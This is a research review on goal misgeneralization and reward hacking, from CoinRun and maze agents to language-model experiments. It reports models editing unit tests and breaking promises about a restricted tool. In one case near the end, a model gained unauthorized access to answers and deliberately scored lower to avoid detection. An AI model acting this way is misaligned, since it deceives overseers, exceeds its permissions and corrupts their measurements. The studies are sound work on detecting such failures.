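Friedl and colleagues use the idea to study honesty in models trained on human judgments. Suppose a model learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from an engineer that are all right. In training, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would think" lead to the same answers. They differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that perfect feedback in training can't rule out a model that imitates the evaluator, if the evaluator would make mistakes on inputs outside training.

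### CoinRun and the wall

Langosco and colleagues adapted Procgen, a collection of simple video games in which a program generates the levels, so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. Their agents typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The variety of levels taught CoinRun agents to handle obstacles and enemies they hadn't seen before, but it didn't teach them to pursue the coin itself, because every level had its coin at the right-hand end.

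An agent still picks up the coin fairly often after it is moved, because the coin lies on the agent's way. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this, which might suggest that it attracted them to some extent. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten random seeds. Their agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, so these agents at least seem to have collected coins by accident.

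Langosco and colleagues then asked whether the agent is drawn to the end of the level itself or to moving in that direction. Their training method uses a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from a given state, and an actor, which is the policy and learns to favour actions that turn out better than the critic estimated. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

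The researchers next made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training, so a policy that maximized the critic's estimate would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right.

The reward was for reaching the coin, but the critic had learned to value being at the wall, and the policy had learned to go right. There was thus one mismatch between the reward and the critic, and another between the critic and the policy. Even a critic that valued the coin correctly would therefore not guarantee a policy that pursued it. The result also counts against the rival explanation that the agent was heading for the tall wall itself.

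### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran a maze experiment that Hubinger had suggested. They trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they later put the cheese in random places, the agent still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region next to the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner was already an imperfect way to find the cheese.

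In a second maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze, so it couldn't rely on location. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the colour and the shape of its old target. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem.

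The training reward was for a yellow line and did not cover gems or red lines. The agent has the wrong goal if the designers wanted lines, but the right one if they wanted yellow things. Here, calling the reward correct means only that it was correct in training.

In both mazes and in CoinRun, the proxy matched the reward perfectly during training. Langosco and colleagues chose their last game because its proxy, collecting keys, doesn't. The agent uses each key to open a chest, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and worth going out of the way for. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, though half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed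 in the corner of the screen, which show what the player is carrying.

### Cases from other systems

In another experiment, the agents changed their own surroundings. Shah and colleagues built a grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple earns 1 point, and hitting a monster without a shield loses 1 point. A shield earns nothing, but it destroys a monster on contact and is then used up. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them and learned to collect shields. When Shah and colleagues ran them for 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and had no more use for shields, but they kept collecting them at the expense of apples.

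The training data contained evidence against the goal "collect shields", since the agents ate some apples for reward and never got reward for a shield. But a policy that overvalued shields still did well enough in 25 steps. These agents collected fewer shields than a pure shield-collector would, but more than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

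Another of their agents learned continually, in a single world that never reset. It earned 1 point for each tree it chopped down, and new trees appeared faster when more trees were left. Under their formula, the chance of a new tree appearing at each step was about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. At first the agent chopped so clumsily that any improvement raised its reward. Then it became good enough to clear the whole forest, and it earned almost no reward for a long time before learning to leave trees standing. Shah and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralization because "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" had both fitted its experience up to then. This case is less convincing than the others, because an agent that has never practised restraint may lack the skill to chop sustainably as well as the goal.

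Goal misgeneralization can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it tended to ask a pointless question such as "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt's instructions described a computer that answers once it knows all the values, but no example showed it answering without asking a question first. The result shows that examples in a prompt can mislead a model, but Gopher is old, so it doesn't show how current models behave.

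The most striking case involved an agent that other researchers had trained to learn from a companion. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each incorrect one. In training, an expert bot often accompanied the agent and visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. No reward depended on following, but an additional training signal taught the network to predict where its companion was.

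Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that always went to wrong spheres. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent that moves at random, even though its observations included the penalties it was collecting. When they instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which did little harm because an agent that does nothing or wanders usually scores 0 or 1. These two tests on one agent give the clearest support for Mikulik's claim that competent failures can be worse than breakdowns. Nobody had designed this agent to fail this way, unlike most of the agents above.

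Shah and colleagues list one more possible case, InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Its training may have contained few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as "give an informative answer unless the request is harmful". That would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the people who compared answers in training to put helpfulness first. If they preferred answers like this one, the model did what the feedback rewarded, and the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed, in a message to Shah and colleagues, that some raters had favoured such answers and others had not. The model's answer would be the same in either case, so only a record of the training feedback could settle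 the question.

These experiments established in 2022 that goal misgeneralization happens. Shah and colleagues point out that they provide little evidence of how often it happens, because the researchers deliberately designed many of the examples to produce it.

### Why does training pick the wrong goal?

The basic cause of goal misgeneralization is that several goals fit the same feedback. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns to book flights by watching Alice choose. Flights differ in cost, number of stops and whether they fly at night. The assistant looks for three weights that explain her choices, then picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight, but the assistant happens to find 1, −5 and 2.

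| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: cost 7, non-stop, night (Alice takes it) | −10 | 9 |
| First choice: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| First choice: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Second choice: cost 8, non-stop, night (Alice takes it) | −11 | 10 |
| Second choice: cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Second choice: cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

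The assistant predicts both of Alice's choices. Now suppose she must pick between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 5 and a night flight that costs 9. Alice scores them −5 and −12, but the assistant scores them 5 and 11, so it books the expensive night flight. The feedback was correct, but in the examples Alice paid more and flew at night only to avoid a stop, so the assistant had no way to tell that she disliked both.

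A third flight choice would remove this particular error. By contrast, no observation can distinguish a reward from its double, but that ambiguity does no harm.

Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, or the policy breaks down when conditions change. Some proxy must also correlate with the reward during training but not afterwards. Most real tasks would meet both conditions, so they can't explain why training sometimes does find the intended goal. Whether it does depends mainly on the inductive bias of the network and its training method. They expect this bias to favour proxies that use simpler features or that come up more often than the reward. For example, a key is a denser target than an opened chest, because the agent has to pick up a key before every chest it opens.

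This explains results better than it predicts them, because it is hard to say in advance which features will be simple for a network to learn. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent preferred colour to shape, but in the maze experiments of Brown and Young (2026), *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, shape usually mattered more than colour. Both studies used convolutional networks, but their objects, network designs and mazes differed, and neither study isolates which difference was responsible. Shah and colleagues accept that the idea of goal misgeneralization shows only that more than one goal is possible, not which one training will produce.

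### Training on more varied situations

If several goals fit the training data, the obvious remedy is to add situations that distinguish them. This works very well in games. Moving the coin in 2% of the CoinRun training levels was enough to change what the agents pursued. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level later found coins anywhere in the level, so the training levels didn't have to include every later coin position.

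The maze agents that kept going to the corner show that a little variety in training isn't always enough. In each of these games, the researchers also already knew which proxy to separate from the goal. Shah and colleagues stress that this is hard to know in general, because some features of the world stay fixed throughout training and nobody thinks to vary them. They imagine an assistant that learned to organize a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. Once the pandemic starts, the assistant keeps booking tables and might even try to talk her out of a video call. To prevent this, its designers would have needed to include a pandemic in the training data.

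Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tested whether a language model could notice what people had missed. They used the cheese maze, with cheese in a corner region of size 0 to 10. They paused training after two thirds of its 75 million steps and showed GPT-4 Turbo 300 of the agent's runs, along with a description of the maze and of the general problem. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 Turbo pointed out that the agent couldn't tell the cheese from the cheese's location, and it suggested placing the cheese elsewhere.

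Nait El Barj and Sautory assumed that they had no reward for the new mazes and could not train in them. They recorded 158 of the agent's runs there, had GPT-4 choose the better of two runs in about 1,800 pairs, and trained a reward model on its choices. GPT-4 tended to choose whichever run came second, so they showed it each pair in both orders. They then finished training the agent in the original mazes on the new reward.

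The agent trained with the new reward did better in the test than an ordinary agent when the region had a size of 2 to 7, or 9, with the largest improvement at 4. It did no better at size 1, probably because the cheese was always in the corner in the original mazes, so the new reward never had a chance to penalize going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Once the cheese was even slightly away from the corner in some mazes, the new reward could amplify that difference. A better reward can therefore help against a reward–result gap, but only if the policy trains in situations where the better reward and the proxy differ.

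### Keeping several hypotheses

Another approach is to keep all the goals that fit the data instead of letting training settle on one. Shah and colleagues describe systems that do this and ask a person whenever those goals imply different actions. Such a system may ask far too often if it acts only when every goal implies the same action. If it instead averages across the goals, its choice depends on each goal's initial weight.

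Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written the proof that behaviour alone can't reveal an irrational agent's reward, tested the approach on CoinRun with Maranhão and other colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023). They first trained an agent with the coin in its usual place. The agent then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and recorded images from the first 50 steps of each. An algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded moments from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

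One version of the agent maximized the average of the two. For the other, a person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the one with the coin, and the agent trained on that candidate for another 100,000 steps. Armstrong and colleagues compared both with an ordinary agent and a simple program that only moves right, sometimes jumping, on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
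|---|---|
| Program that only moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent barely beat the program, and Armstrong and colleagues think it did so by avoiding monsters and pits. They describe the last result as more than a fourfold improvement, which is true of the lead over the program (16.2 points, against 3.6 for the ordinary agent). The new agent's coin score was 12.6 points above the ordinary agent's 59%, an improvement of about a fifth, and it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

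The paper's title overstates the result by calling the problem solved. The agent could explore levels with moved coins before its test, so someone had already found the situation that exposes the proxy. Two of the authors worked for the company Aligned AI, and the algorithm is proprietary, so outside researchers can't easily repeat the result. Still, a single human choice between two pictures improved performance by about 6 points and took far less effort than labelling the rewards in new levels.

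### Looking for the worst level

Training on varied levels may not prevent goal misgeneralization if the levels that distinguish the goals are rare, because an agent that maximizes its average reward loses little by failing on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed training agents to minimize worst-case regret instead, and tested this in generated grid mazes, including versions of the cheese-in-the-corner and keys-and-chests tasks.

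The experiments compared two kinds of training. The standard method, domain randomization, draws levels at random and maximizes the average reward across them. In regret-based environment design, a second process looks for levels where the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best achievable score, and trains it more on those. In the corridor example, an agent that always goes right would repeatedly be given the rare level with the coin at the far left.

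Agents trained by domain randomization misgeneralized their goals. Those trained by the regret-based methods were more robust, although the methods didn't always find a policy with the lowest worst-case regret, and the guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove covers only policies close to that optimum. The program that chooses levels must also estimate regret without knowing the best achievable score, and it can only choose levels that its generator can produce. Within these limits, regret-based training is the most principled remedy in this group, because the designers don't have to guess which proxy the agent will learn, as long as the set includes a level that exposes it.

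### Predicting goals from the training history

Designers might also try to predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young tried this with 298 agents. Each learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and most then trained on a second object. Some trained with an irrelevant object also in the maze. Brown and Young then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, recording which object it reached first in each of 100 mazes per pair.

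The agents' choices in these unfamiliar mazes were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, like a chess rating, correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs that Brown and Young had held back. After training on a second object, agents still favoured features that only their first goal had. A feature that appeared in both goals became more attractive, which limited how much the agent learned about the second goal's other feature.

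Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. Every colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its colour's and its shape's. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 4, all values start at 0, and the two features share each increase equally:

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
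| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the third row, the black cross is already worth 2 when the second stage begins because of its shape. It needs only 2 more points, so black gets 1 instead of 2. If this agent later has to choose between a red ring and a black ring, it chooses the red one, even though it was most recently trained on black crosses. In the full model, some features can also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another.

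Brown and Young describe each agent with 10 such values, although its network has 4.8 million parameters, and they use the same 57 settings for all 298 agents. When they fitted the settings only to agents trained on one object, the model predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences.

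The study is better evidence of how goals generalize than of how they go wrong, because a choice between a red ring and a black ring has no right answer for an agent that learned to find crosses. It used one network design, one learning algorithm and one random seed per agent. Its most useful implication for remedies is that further training on a correct goal may add to an old proxy instead of replacing it. Brown and Young had in mind language models, which companies train in several stages, some meant to shape the values the model acts on.

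## Do language models learn objectives that differ from their training reward?

Language models can learn a rule that differs from their training reward, and researchers have deliberately produced this effect in several experiments since 2025. It is much less clear how often it happens when commercial models are trained. When a commercial model cheats on a task, the cause may be a reward–result gap, or the reward may have favored cheating, and outsiders rarely know what the reward was. Researchers who build their own training tasks can make sure the reward is correct, so their experiments give the clearest evidence, although the tasks are artificial and most of the models are small.

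### A correct reward that taught the letter A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models in a setting much like CoinRun. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions, and had another language model write wrong options that resembled common mistakes. In one version of the 1,266 training questions, the correct answer was always option A. In an otherwise identical control version, its position was random.

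Researchers used GRPO to train ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A model earned reward for using the requested format and for choosing the correct option, so a wrong answer never earned the reward for correctness. But when the correct option was always A, a model could earn as much by always choosing A as by solving every problem.

The test used 135 new problems with the answers in random positions. After the control training, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got about 67% right and chose A 33% of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. The accuracy of the Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models kept high accuracy. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't determine which models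 learn the shortcut, but they don't identify what does.

The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the reward took no account of it. This made it possible to check whether a model had forgotten how to solve the problems. Using another language model as a judge, Mishra and colleagues counted how often the reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose a wrong option:

| Model | After control training | After training with the answer at A | After further training with random positions |
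|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

In one problem, the 3-billion-parameter model correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but answered A. After training with the answer at A, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got about 74% of the test problems wrong, and the judge found its reasoning correct in more than half of those. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct number in the reasoning, put that share at about 39%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, especially for the 3-billion-parameter model, where the stricter check found 19% instead of 66%. By either measure, the model kept much of its ability but stopped using it to choose an answer, as Shah and colleagues' definition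 of goal misgeneralization requires.

The training schedule may have contributed. The models answered with a letter alone in the first stage and learned to write reasoning before the answer only in the last stage. By then, a susceptible model may already have settled on A. Introducing the reasoning earlier might give a different result.

The habit spread to questions the models had not trained on. On 50 questions from subjects such as biology and logic, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A between 72% and 80% of the time, depending on the run, compared with 24% to 32% after control training. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between a career of killing people for money and one of honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when they swapped the options. The control model chose killing at most 4% of the time in either position. Like moving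 the coin in CoinRun, the swap shows that the model was choosing the position and had no preference for the harmful career. This is only one question, however, and most of the other models barely changed their answers to it.

Another 200 training steps with random positions repaired some models but not others. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose the harmful career in 70% of samples when it was option A, and in two of its runs it chose A for about 84% of the 50 general questions. A developer who tested a model only on mathematics could therefore think the shortcut was gone when it still affected other questions.

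Mishra and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" in their title, but their reward had no error to exploit, so this is a reward–result gap. It goes further than the 2022 example in which Gopher asked needless questions, because the misleading examples were in the training rather than in a prompt. It is weaker as evidence about goals, because always choosing A takes no planning, and "shortcut" describes it about as well as "goal" does.

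### Honest answers with suspect reasoning

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether a model can learn to cheat from examples in which nobody cheats. They used short programming problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. For instance, a problem might ask for the smallest of three numbers, with a test that expects 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. An honest program fails that test. To pass, a program must include a special case that returns the wrong answer for exactly those inputs, and Azarbal and colleagues counted any such program as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

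1. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote programs under an instruction to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing them. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten attempts per problem and kept only honest programs. A language model screened out the hacks, and the researchers found two or three more by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples, but removed the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

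The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more on new problems of the same kind than it had before fine-tuning. When the researchers trained on the same examples but kept the instruction, the model hacked less than before fine-tuning, as one would expect from training on honest programs.

They attribute this to the reasoning in the examples, where the model sometimes considered cheating even though it then wrote a legitimate program. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In the example about the smallest number, it considered adding a condition to get around the faulty test, then wrote the correct program. Fine-tuning makes the whole text more likely, including the thought of cheating, so the model considers cheating more often on new problems and sometimes does it.

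A rival explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a copy of itself, even though the text doesn't express the trait. This should work mainly when the two models are the same, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. But for every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in. So subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, though it may account for the effect being strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

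Whether the training signal was correct depends on what it was supposed to judge. The model was trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce selected texts, and the filter that selected them took the place of a reward. The filter classified the final programs correctly but did not check the reasoning, so it would be incomplete if the goal were a model that doesn't plan to cheat. Azarbal and colleagues describe the training and test problems as coming from the same distribution, but a commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* replied that there was still a shift, since the training examples excluded hacks and the test did not.

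I think the mismatch in prompts is a bigger limitation. The examples contained reasoning that responded to an instruction, and the model then learned to produce that reasoning without the instruction. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't usually create this mismatch, because the policy learns from its own attempts at the prompts it sees. Azarbal and colleagues say their mechanism is almost certainly not why commercial models hack today. They agreed with readers that training on the programs without the reasoning would be a valuable test of whether the reasoning causes the effect.

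### Training on one task can ruin another

A correct reward can also make a model worse at tasks the reward doesn't score. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models that behave this way in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each multiple-choice question, then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on the answers of two invented characters. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B. Bob does the opposite. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time.

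Next, they trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. Its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although these were the same questions with a different label. Training on B questions had the opposite effect.

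Barzdukas and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a mixture of fixed policies, each with a weight *w*. Each policy also has a score η, and a higher score gives it a larger weight. If *r*ᵢ is the average reward that policy *i* earns in training, and *r̄* is the average reward of the whole mixture, then training changes the scores as follows:

rate of change of ηᵢ = *w*ᵢ × (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

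Suppose Alice and Bob each have a weight of 0.5, and on A questions Alice earns 0.6 on average and Bob earns nothing. The mixture earns 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. With enough training, only the policies with the highest reward survive. A policy's behavior on B questions doesn't affect its weight, because it earns no reward there.

By the same formula, if two policies both earn the highest reward but one starts with twice the weight of the other, that policy's score rises twice as fast, so its lead grows. In CoinRun, this would mean that if a half-trained agent already went right more often than it went for the coin, a correct reward would widen the difference. An early bias could become a settled habit in this way, but the argument assumes that training only reweights policies and never changes them. Yue and colleagues' finding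 that trained models mostly solve problems their base models could already solve gives this assumption some support.

A larger version had six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered questions with three of the labels and refused the rest. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the others.

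Another version used years as labels. One policy answered questions labelled 2024 and refused later ones, another answered questions up to 2025, and another up to 2026. Training on 2025 questions made the model answer questions up to 2025, and further training on 2026 questions extended this to 2026, but the model still refused every question labelled 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues use this result to question whether developers can keep a model safe by regularly retraining it on recent tasks. But none of their policies answered 2027 questions, so the model's refusal of those questions follows from the design. The result would have been more informative if some policies had answered 2027 questions and training had still not selected them.

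The effect held with other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and with two different sets of questions in place of labels. Barzdukas and colleagues made these changes one at a time and found it hard to combine them. The experiments show that a correct reward on part of a model's work can select for bad behaviour elsewhere if that behaviour is already present. The researchers introduced the behaviour themselves, so the results don't show whether ordinary training would produce it.

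### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

Researchers can test whether a commercial model has learned to pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn high reward without representing a grader at all, as the CoinRun agent presumably does.

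When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and one that follows the developers' wishes behave identically. To tell them apart, one can change what the model believes about the grader and watch its behaviour. Stating the new belief in the prompt doesn't work reliably, because capable models may recognize it as a test and choose whatever they think the test is looking for. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs through fine-tuning:

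1. They picked a trivial choice in programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension.
2. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and forum threads about an invented world in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences were the other way round.
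4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used comprehensions.

For a feature *f*, a grader G and another party D, the measure is

grader gap = rate of *f* (G prefers *f*, D prefers the opposite) − rate of *f* (G prefers the opposite, D prefers *f*)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means the model follows the other party's preferences over the grader's. The documents describe only what the grader and the other party prefer, never how AI models behave, so the model can't produce a gap by imitating AI models described in them.

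The other party is necessary because a belief about one party can spread to others. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues used documents about a single party and could not identify what a model had learned to please. For example, they trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European Union law requires comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, so it used comprehensions. Making the two parties disagree rules out this explanation.

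For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues use differences in log-odds, because differences in percentages understate changes near 0% or 100%. They convert each rate *p* to ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) and then subtract. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41 and a rise from 98% to 99% is 0.70.

They applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training, so the results may not hold for the version OpenAI released. For each snapshot they fine-tuned 36 models, covering three style choices, six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law), and both directions. Across 14 programming evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest snapshot to the latest, whichever party it was paired with. The gaps between the other parties stayed flat or changed much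 less, though they should also have grown if later snapshots were only better at learning from the documents. The rise was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of programming style. In one test, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a programming task but can get access only by promising its supervisor not to use it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leaders who demand honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with gaps calculated from the rounded percentages.

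| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late snapshot already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore changed very little, while learning that it rewards honesty almost stopped the promise-breaking. The late snapshot may already have been acting as if graders care only about finished tasks. Both sets of documents made the early snapshot more honest, perhaps because they brought honesty to its attention. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The difference between the effects of the two sets of documents was small early in training and large late in training.

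This is strong evidence that o3's honesty came to depend on its beliefs about the grader during that run. It is not direct evidence of a reward–result gap, because the method doesn't check whether the run's rewards were correct. If they were, a reward-seeking model would have received as much reward as one that cared about the task, and the two would behave differently only when nobody grades them or the grader is wrong.

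To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. But on the three other evaluations, the copy trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to that copy's weak training and the original model's lean towards the grader. This explanation is plausible, but it makes a gap near zero hard to interpret.

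Other limitations make it harder to generalize from the results:

- The rising trend comes from a single training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks.
- The researchers had to adjust the documents and the fine-tuning many times before the method worked reliably. If it finds no reward-seeking in a new model, the reason may be a poor setup.
- Fine-tuning may change more than the intended belief. Comparisons between snapshots are less exposed to this, since all of them went through the same procedure.
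- Models sometimes failed to recall the invented facts in more complex tasks.
- The method compares only the parties that the researchers chose, so some other influence could matter more to the model than any of them.

In the discussion under a shorter post also titled *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers expected that training on fake documents might stop working on more capable models, because those models could notice that the documents' claims are false.

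### When the reward pays for cheating

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares correct and flawed rewards from the same starting point, on a task in which a model explains a decision by citing the features behind it. The model scored 0.731 before reinforcement learning. After 150 training steps on an exact reward, two runs scored 0.838 and 0.905 on cases not seen in training. When the reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to explain the decision, the model learned to cite unnecessary features, in one case eight when three would have been enough. When the reward depended only on the final outcome, 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from, and its score fell to 0.714.

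In this experiment, the flawed check led to reward hacking, the sparse reward led to weak optimization, and the exact reward worked. This balances the experiments above by showing that a correct reward need not teach a shortcut. But only two runs used the exact reward, and nothing suggests that the unseen cases were designed to separate the intended skill from a proxy, as moving the coin does.

Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models trained with flawed rewards. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained the open models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks with a reward for passing unit tests, and both learned to pass by editing the tests. After this training, the average gap in the grader's favour, across pairings of the grader with users, leadership and EU law, rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This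 agreed with Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had taken to reward-seeking faster and more openly. The comparison is less natural for Kimi K2.5, because the documents concern OpenAI's grader and OpenAI didn't make the model.

The invented documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the increase suggests that the models became generally more inclined to do whatever they believe a grader rewards.

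*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues in November 2025, studied the same problem in Anthropic's production training. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that when training rewards cheating, models also misbehave on prompts unlike those they trained on. The cheating is not a reward–result gap, because the reward was exploitable and the model exploited it. The wider misbehaviour is harder to classify. The reward had encouraged cheating on the training tasks but had never scored the new prompts, so the flaw in the reward doesn't by itself explain how the model behaves on them.

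A partial remedy from this line of work is inoculation prompting, in which the model is instructed during training to do the unwanted thing, so that cheating no longer violates the prompt. The model is still rewarded for cheating, but it behaves better afterwards on other tasks. Azarbal and colleagues did roughly the reverse. They removed an instruction that had encouraged hacking, and the model then hacked more. In both cases, what the model learned depended on the instructions used in training as well as on which outputs the training favoured.

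### Grader awareness in newer models

Some newer models represent their graders without special fine-tuning. Much of the evidence comes from system cards, the reports companies publish on how they tested their models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor that reads the model's internal activity during training. The monitor found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. This figure depends on how well the monitor works, and a model can be aware of a grader without working for its approval.

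A case in the card for Claude Mythos Preview is more suggestive. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It adjusted its behaviour to a possible overseer and gave up part of its score to avoid detection, so it was not simply maximizing its score.

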